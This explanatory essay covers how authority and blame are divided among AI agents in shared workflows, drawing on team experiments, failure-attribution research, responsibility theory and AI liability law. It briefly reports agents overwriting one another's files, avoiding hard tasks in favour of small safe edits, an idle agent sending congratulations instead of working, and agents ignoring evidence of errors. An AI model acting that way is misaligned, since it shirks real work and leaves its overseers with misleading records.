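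Making agents choose one after another can remove a blameless outcome. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles each pick a red, white or blue costume, and their dance team needs a woman and a man in the same colour. If they choose separately and arrive in three different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann picks last, she can match one of the men, so a mismatch is her fault alone. If she picks first, either man could have matched her, so they share the blame. For the board and the governor, neither order removes every blameless outcome. An operator can check two or three agents with a table, but Jiang and Naumov prove that the general problem is computationally hard, so an operator with many agents should not expect a fast test that always works.

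None of this predicts how agents behave. In the seizure experiment, every student could have guaranteed a report by leaving the room, so under the definition all the silent ones are equally to blame, whether there was one other listener or four. But the students were much slower to act in the larger group. A sole decider can also be careless. A billing agent that pays every claim unread satisfies the theorems, whereas the safety lead in the sepsis experiments helped because it tested and repaired the program. Clear blame isn't always the main goal either. Under the two-key rule, nobody is to blame for a missed launch, but a wrongful launch is much less likely.

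### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

In programming experiments published in March 2026, Mieczkowski and colleagues at Princeton compared teams of agents whose work was divided in advance with teams that divided it themselves. Teams of one to five agents wrote twenty small functions, each in its own file, for a maths library, a sales analysis or a drawing program. All the agents in a team ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the assigned teams, an ordinary program allocated the functions, giving each chain of dependent functions to one agent. In the self-organised teams, the agents saw a common task list, exchanged messages and claimed the tasks they wanted.

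The possible speedup depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup from *s* workers as 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 times when half is, and 1.2 times when 20% is. The researchers tested all three cases, and the table shows medians across them.

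| Measure | Assigned beforehand | Self-organised |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

A typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than a single agent would have. Its agents overwrote one another's files and started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to round to two. The system had a lock on each file to prevent simultaneous edits, but an agent could still replace another agent's finished file a minute later.

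Self-organised teams coped better with slow members because an agent that finished early could take over unclaimed work. In the assigned teams, agents with nothing left to do sometimes only sent messages. One Gemini agent kept reporting that it was idle and congratulating its teammate while the teammate still had a chain of functions to finish.

The speed figures probably make the self-organised teams look faster than they were. Only their runs timed out and needed repeating, 91 times in total, and the researchers left out those that still failed after the repeats. But the experiment did not test a lead agent, because the program that assigned the work knew every dependency in advance. On a real project, somebody has to discover the dependencies. An orchestrator that divided the work badly might do no better than agents choosing their own tasks.

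### Google's comparison of five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, two of which had an orchestrator. It used six benchmarks and nine models, and gave each arrangement the same total budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed the workers and checked their results. In decentralised teams, equal peers debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the workers talk to one another.

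| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | none |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

On average, teams with an orchestrator did no better than teams of equal peers, and neither did much better than a single agent. But results varied widely by task. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where workers could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a crafting game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team gave those steps to different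 agents and used its budget on messages.

The error-amplification column estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures. The results still fit the idea that somebody should compare the workers' answers before using them, which the independent teams never did.

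The hybrid teams had by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who did what. Fayol might have predicted this, since a worker in a hybrid team receives messages from both its orchestrator and its peers. But Kim and colleagues attributed the failures to the overall complexity of the procedure and did not test whether contradictory instructions caused them.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would pass that mark more often, leaving fewer tasks where a team helps. The best team size also depends on the budget. They estimate that if the total budget is fixed, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets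 Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let the total grow with the team and found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents when building applications.

### How Cursor gave up on equal peers

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, described how it had organised much larger teams. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote more than a million lines of code. The first design had no orchestrator. According to ZenML, which collects accounts of deployed systems, all the agents had equal status, recorded their work in a shared file and used locks so that no two could claim the same task. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of Cursor's experience, adds that twenty agents did only as much work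 as two or three would have.

Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read freely and a write fails if the data has changed since the agent read it. This made the system less fragile, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for solving a hard problem from start to finish. Coordinating writes deals with duplicated authority, but giving difficult tasks an owner is a separate problem.

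*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes Cursor's final design, in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor was describing its own system and reported no controlled comparison, so its account cannot show how much of the improvement came from the planners. The account is consistent with the Princeton result that agents coordinate badly when they choose their own tasks, and it covers a project whose tasks nobody had listed in advance.

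### Choosing by resource and duty

It is better to choose between one decision-maker and several separately for each resource and each duty, since the evidence favours neither for a whole workflow. One authority should control every write that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email to a customer. Where missing a fault would do serious harm, several agents should look for faults, provided that they do so independently. If one of these agents can object to what the authority wants to do, someone must have the power to settle the dispute, and everyone must know what happens until then.

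| In the shop | Who can change it | Who looks for faults | Who settles a dispute | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund payment | billing | fraud checker and any agent that reads the case | clerk | hold the money |
| Message to the customer | customer-message | billing, for amounts and dates | clerk | send only an acknowledgement |
| Case note | any agent, with version checks | any agent | billing | keep both versions |

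The case note can have several writers because a mistake in it is easy to correct. The payment service, rather than an agent, can be the single authority over payments if each refund has one idempotency key, whichever agent requests it. The key does not stop the service from paying a false claim, so the service must also refuse any refund that the fraud checker has not cleared.

When more agents can stop a payment, more valid payments are held up. If two checkers each object to 5% of valid refunds, and their mistakes are independent, together they hold up almost 10%. At 1,000 valid refunds a day, the clerk would have nearly a hundred of these cases to review and would soon start to skim them. The shop could let every agent report a concern but stop a payment only for specific findings, such as an earlier claim for the same item.

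Holding is also the wrong default when delay does harm. An aircraft can't stop in the air while someone decides whether it should climb, so the rule after Überlingen specifies which order pilots should follow. The shop would need a similar rule for when a thief is using a customer's card. The agent that notices should be able to freeze the card at once, because the bank can unfreeze it later but may not recover the money.

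An agent with sole authority can also hang or crash. The shop should name a successor in advance and use a lease and a fencing token so that the two agents never have authority to pay at the same time.

### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many companies already divide work with a RACI chart, which lists tasks in rows and people in columns. Each cell shows whether a person does the work (responsible, R), is accountable for it (A), is consulted before a decision (C) or is informed afterwards (I). The usual rule is that each task has exactly one A. In an office, that person both makes sure that the task gets done and answers for the result. An agent can't answer for the result, so an A in its column can mean only that it owns the task, in the sense of making sure that it gets done.

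| Task | Intake | Billing | Customer-message | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for fraud | R | I | | A |
| Pay the refund | C | A, R | I | |
| Inform the customer | | C | A, R | |

The chart makes responsibility gaps easy to spot, because each one appears as a row without an A. A row with two As is likely to cause a dispute. Like the shop's list of duties, though, the chart can't show a task that nobody listed.

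The chart is much worse at showing duplicated authority, because it lists tasks and not resources. The customer-message agent has only an I for paying the refund, which suggests that it is just informed of the payment. But the chart would look the same if that agent still had the refund tool and could pay $80 on its own. Even an accurate chart of duties therefore doesn't show whether the agents' permissions match it.

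The letters C and I also don't settle disputes. When billing consults intake, the chart doesn't show whether billing may go ahead if intake objects, or how long it should wait if intake doesn't reply. The Tupolev's crew similarly had two advisers and no clear rule about which one to obey.

The shop can keep its chart and add four columns: which agents have credentials to change the resource, who can stop a change, who settles a dispute, and what happens in the meantime. It should fill in the credentials column from the payment service's own access list, because that list would include a forgotten refund tool.

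## Working out who answers for a failure

A chart with a credentials column shows the shop which agents could have paid a refund. Once $160 has gone out instead of $80, the shop also needs to find out which agent's step caused the loss, which person or organisation must answer for it, and who can change the workflow to prevent a repeat. These may be three different parties. The billing agent may have made the second payment, its vendor may owe the shop compensation under a contract, and the only person able to take the refund tool away from an agent may be the employee who manages the payment service's access list.

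### What a log has to hold

To find the step that caused a failure, somebody has to reconstruct what each agent knew and did. A transcript of the agents' own messages is often not enough. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 failed runs whose logs held only what the agents had written. They judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of these failures, because the logs left out the instructions and messages the agents had received.

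A fuller log of the double refund might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Who assigned the refund | What it read | What it changed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | billing | intake; billing accepted | order record, version 7: nothing refunded | nothing | duty to issue refunds |
| 10:00:20 | customer-message | nobody | order record, version 7: nothing refunded | paid $80 | refund tool, granted by the shop for small complaints |
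| 10:00:24 | billing | intake; billing accepted | nothing new | paid $80 | duty to issue refunds |

Both agents relied on version 7, so the billing agent paid based on a stale read. The log also shows that nobody had assigned this refund to the customer-message agent, which paid because it had the tool. A transcript would contain only two messages, each correctly reporting an $80 refund.

Chen and colleagues' traces record each agent's input, output and tool calls, along with its prompt, its tools and the system's design. These records cover what an agent read and changed, but not which tasks it was assigned or accepted. Records of assignment and acceptance have to come from the program that hands out tasks, such as the one that keeps the shop's list of duties. The information in the authority column has to come from whoever grants permissions.

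The log should cover the harness as well as the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the text of Who&When, the source of most of their 95 failed runs. They found that in 25 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model provider stopped the orchestrator, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed an agent for all 25 failures, and in 21 of them they chose an agent other than the orchestrator. A developer who trusted those labels might have rewritten the web surfer's prompt and left the script unchanged.

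### How often models find the failing step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each run with the agent and the step responsible for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. The labelling took the three of them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels.

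The researchers then gave language models the same job. A model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the Magentic-One runs, which are longer on average than the others, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

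Results in 2026 are much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method that works backwards from the failure:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there.
3. It marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents made no progress.
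4. It picks up to four candidate steps and has a model judge whether repairing each one would have saved the run. It does not rerun the agents.

Newer models also do well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the error. In the table, the long runs are those of Magentic-One and the short runs are all the others. The last row gives the best figure from these newer models in each column, so it combines results from different models.

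| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Newer models, asked directly | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, because Liao and colleagues used all 184 runs, while the percentages for the newer models fit a test set of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If that was the test set, 39.3% means 11 correct answers out of 28. In both rows, though, a model now usually names the right agent but picks the wrong step on a long run more often than not.

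More complete logs also make it easier to trace a failure to its source. Chen and colleagues collected another 220 failures, with full traces, and had a model search them for the responsible agent and step. The model found the agent in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun parts of the failed job to test possible explanations raised step accuracy only to 33%.

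Some models may hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. On short runs, the classifier picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model picked it 14% of the time with the best prompt. Part of the gap may be because the classifier had learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had not.

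At these rates, a shop can use a model to choose which part of a log to read first, but it should not rely on the model's answer to decide which vendor pays.

### Experts who disagree about the cause

All these scores rest on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer, which Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had three experts work independently through 289 runs and mark every step that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might find it reasonable to start by writing code.

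The experts did disagree, but the figures probably overstate how much. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a dispute over a minor slip counts as much as one over the main error.

Who is responsible also depends on how the decisive error is defined. In the earlier example, a false claim got through when the intake agent searched only by email address and the review agent approved its one-line summary. Under the Who&When rule, the intake agent made the decisive error, because its search came first. Chen and colleagues instead consider a run recoverable until a later agent whose job is to catch the mistake fails to do so, and they blame that later step. By their rule, the review agent is responsible if its job included checking the search and not just the summary. Applying this rule requires a record of what each agent had agreed to do.

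The error can also start before the labelled step. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of them the error was traced to a point before the human label, typically three steps earlier. Often the plan already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled agent acted on it. The count is uncertain because a language model did the annotation, but in such cases a developer who corrects only the labelled step leaves the bad plan in place.

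### Why an omission has no step to find

The missing fraud check is harder to trace than any of these because the log has no entry for it and each logged step looks right on its own.

The Who&When definition can be stretched to cover the case. If the intake agent had run a fraud check, the shop would have caught a false claim, so the intake agent's step was a decisive error. The same is true of the billing agent and the customer-message agent. The rule that the earliest error counts then selects the intake agent only because it acted first.

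*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a similar case, in which a patient stays ill because his doctor forgets to treat him. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have given him the medicine, yet it seems wrong to call their inaction a cause of his illness. To resolve this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and don't treat other doctors' patients. An omission counts as a cause only if acting would have been at least as normal as what actually happened, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts.

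Nobody at the shop had assigned the fraud check to any agent, so by this test none of the agents' omissions was a cause. The abnormal event was the shop's failure to assign a check that its own policy required. A person made that mistake, probably weeks before the customer wrote in, and a log that starts when the case opens will not contain it. The shop therefore also needs a record of who approved each agent's instructions and tools, and when. To detect the missing check, it has to compare the log with its list of duties.

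Agents also fail to act on problems within their own tasks. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. If four agents in turn ignored the same warning, naming one step as the cause is close to arbitrary.

### Degrees of responsibility

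An investigator can measure how close each agent came to making the difference instead of choosing one culprit. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent alone. An agent that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

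Their example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides. Nothing else has to change, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, a single switch makes no difference. Five others would have to switch first, which would bring the vote to 6–5, and only then would one more vote decide it. So *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. (Under Naumov and Tao's stricter test, no voter in the 11–0 election would be to blame, since none could have guaranteed another result.)

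The measure gives these results for the shop, assuming that every agent could have searched the claims database:

| Outcome | *k* | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The customer receives $160 | 0 | 1 for billing, 1 for customer-message |
| The customer receives at least $80 | 1 | 1/2 for each of the two |
| Nobody checks the claim, ignoring who had the duty | 0 | 1 for each of the three agents |
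| Nobody checks the claim, using Halpern's idea of what is normal | none | 0 for every agent |

Like the two factories on the river, each agent could have prevented the overpayment. Either agent alone would have paid the customer the first $80, so each is less responsible for that payment. The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, as the first row shows, so they can't be used to split an $80 loss between two vendors.

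The two rows on the fraud check differ completely. Any agent could have prevented the omission by running the check, so without information about duties the formula assigns full responsibility to all three. It would do the same for every clerk with access to the database. When the formula takes normality into account, all of the agents drop to 0, and the responsibility moves to whoever should have assigned the check. This result depends on an accurate record of duties.

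Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew before it acted. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should expect, averaged over the situations it thinks possible. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one of them has live bullets, and none knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the customer-message agent's context gave it reason to believe there was a 5% chance that billing was also paying. It would be fully responsible for an overpayment if billing was paying and not responsible otherwise, so its degree of blame is 0.05.

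The result changes if one asks what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its dangers, although the medical literature describes them well. In the shop, the customer-message agent would bear far more blame if a notice that billing had accepted the refund was waiting in its mailbox. Part of this question is easier to settle for a software agent than for a doctor in court, because a full log preserves the text the agent was given.

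Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, applied both measures to plans carried out by groups of agents and proved that the measures can be computed efficiently for many such plans. The measures are also useful before anything goes wrong. If three independent checkers would each stop a false claim, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for stopping it, and the shop can lose any two of them and still stop the claim. A lone checker has a degree of 1, which marks it as a single point of failure.

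Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to whoever acted. The results are therefore not moral or legal judgements, and a degree of 1 for the billing agent doesn't make it financially liable.

### Many hands

An organisation may know exactly what each of its members did and still find nobody who deserves blame for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that so many officials contribute to government decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top or to blame everyone together. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions were a cause of the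 result, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects several familiar excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it excuses everyone else too, and nobody is responsible. Executives also can't plead ignorance of a particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who gives two agents the same refund tool, for example, can't plead ignorance of a double payment, because that result is predictable.

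Even so, Thompson accepts that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the blame individuals deserve can add up to less than the damage.

People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience and its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, it is unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. It is an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no identifiable person or organisation must answer.

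The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and the pilots. In the shop, that person would be the clerk who signs off the refunds.

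Other philosophers doubt that such gaps are common. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that existing ways of holding people accountable are flexible enough to handle new technology. Many failures in shared workflows support this doubt. A person can predict from an access list that two agents may pay the same refund, and from a list of duties that nobody will check for fraud, even though nobody can predict each sentence a language model will write. Matthias's argument is stronger when agents that all had sensible instructions produce a harm that no reasonable test would have revealed.

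### Naming the person who can repair the process

Thompson's remedy is to assign responsibility before a failure occurs. An organisation names people to oversee its structure and to fix faults in it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and the actions of many people then lead to a disaster, it is clear who failed in their duty. These overseers must be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and they must know the organisation well. The two requirements conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues and friends. Thompson also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem that arises from many people being involved.

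Thompson thinks an inquiry that avoids naming people gives poor guidance on how to fix what went wrong. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks chose not to judge individuals. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the decision was understandable but harmful, because later officials need to know which failures came from the structure and which from people's choices.

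In the shop, the person who can repair a fault is seldom the one closest to it:

| Failure | Agent's step | Who must answer | Who can repair the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | two payments, each valid alone | the shop; perhaps a vendor, by contract | whoever controls refund access and idempotency keys |
| Missing fraud check | none | the shop | whoever turns policy into agents' instructions |
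| False claim approved after one quick search | the search, or the review that let it pass | the shop; perhaps a vendor, by contract | whoever defines what the checker must examine |
| Answer printed by the harness after a crash | none | the company running the system | the engineer who maintains the harness |

In a small shop, the same person may fill every cell of the last column. That person should know they are listed there and be able to change the agents' tools without asking someone unfamiliar with the problem.

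### Approvers who cannot examine what they sign

Naming a person as responsible does little good if that person has no time to review the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a decision that nobody has both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand. The setting is software development, where agents write changes, automatic tests run, and a human must approve each change before release.

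The argument is that approval is meaningful if agents produce decisions no faster than a reviewer can examine them. Adding agents doesn't give the reviewer more time, so at some point the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision and approves whatever has passed the tests. The records don't show this change, because an approval given without understanding leaves the same entry as a careful one.

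By the shop's figures, a clerk who needs four minutes to examine a refund can examine 105 in a seven-hour day. If the shop requires the clerk to sign all 1,000 of the day's refunds, the clerk has about 25 seconds for each. This puts the clerk in the position Elish describes, with their name on every payment, including those that turn out to be fraudulent.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automatic tests makes the vacuum worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at the extra passing results instead of the work. They observed no reviewers, their examples are schematic, and they state that their conclusion needs no empirical validation because it follows from their assumptions. The part about limited time does follow, but the claim about tests depends on how people behave, and it could be wrong wherever tests remove enough routine errors to leave reviewers more time for the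 rest.

Their conclusion also depends on each decision needing its own human approval. They suggest instead giving someone ownership of a batch of decisions or of the whole system. In the shop, a manager could answer for the refund rules, check a random sample of refunds each day and halt payments if the sample looks bad. That manager would have both authority and capacity over the process, though not over each $80 refund.

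### What the law settles

When one company runs the system, courts and legislators have been reluctant to accept the excuse that the software did it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a shop whose customer-message agent promises a refund.

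California law includes a similar principle. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A refund workflow would probably not count as high-risk.

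The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses like hiring until as late as December 2027, so an operator should check the amended text for the date that applies.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. It is guidance rather than a statute, and it advises organisations to limit what agents can do before deploying them and to keep humans meaningfully accountable for the results.

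### Agents from several suppliers

These rules are clearest about a company's responsibility to its customers. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can make a claim against the shop, no matter who built the agent. The rules are much less clear about how several suppliers should divide a loss.

Suppose a different company built each of the shop's three agents. After the double refund, the suppliers of the billing agent and the customer-message agent can each truthfully say that their agent's payment would have been correct if the other agent had not paid. The shop gave both agents the tool, so it will probably bear the loss unless a contract provides otherwise.

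The harder case is one where an agent chooses its own helpers. An orchestrator from one company may hand a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's, without any person having chosen that combination. Srinivasan identifies three places where existing American law has trouble with this:

- Product liability law has rules for makers of components, but they assume that someone chose the components in advance. It is uncertain whether the orchestrator's developer counts as the assembler of a product whose parts it never selected.
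- An employer answers for what its workers do with its authority. When agents delegate across company boundaries by themselves, it is hard to show who authorised the last one.
- Courts can divide liability among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and the companies often keep no record of what passed between their agents.

AB 316 prevents each company from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not determine which company's AI caused the harm. Srinivasan writes that under the EU Act, an agent that calls another provider's tool while running can spread liability over so many parties that none can see the whole chain.

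Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a standard way to identify agents and a record of every handoff between them, listing the agent, its developer, its instructions and its output. Some of the technical groundwork exists, since the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the American standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. The law could also presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer shows otherwise. An injured person would then have someone to sue, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep good records. But the presumption could be harsh on a developer whose orchestrator gave sound instructions that another company's agent ignored.

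Records alone would not be enough to decide such cases. Even with every agent's messages in one log, the best methods for finding the failing step still miss it in most long runs, and here each company would hold only its own part of the log. Until the law is clearer, the shop can settle some of this by contract. It can require suppliers to name any outside agents that their own agents may call, to record handoffs under a shared case number and keep those records for a fixed period, and to agree in advance who pays when two agents each make a valid payment on the same claim.
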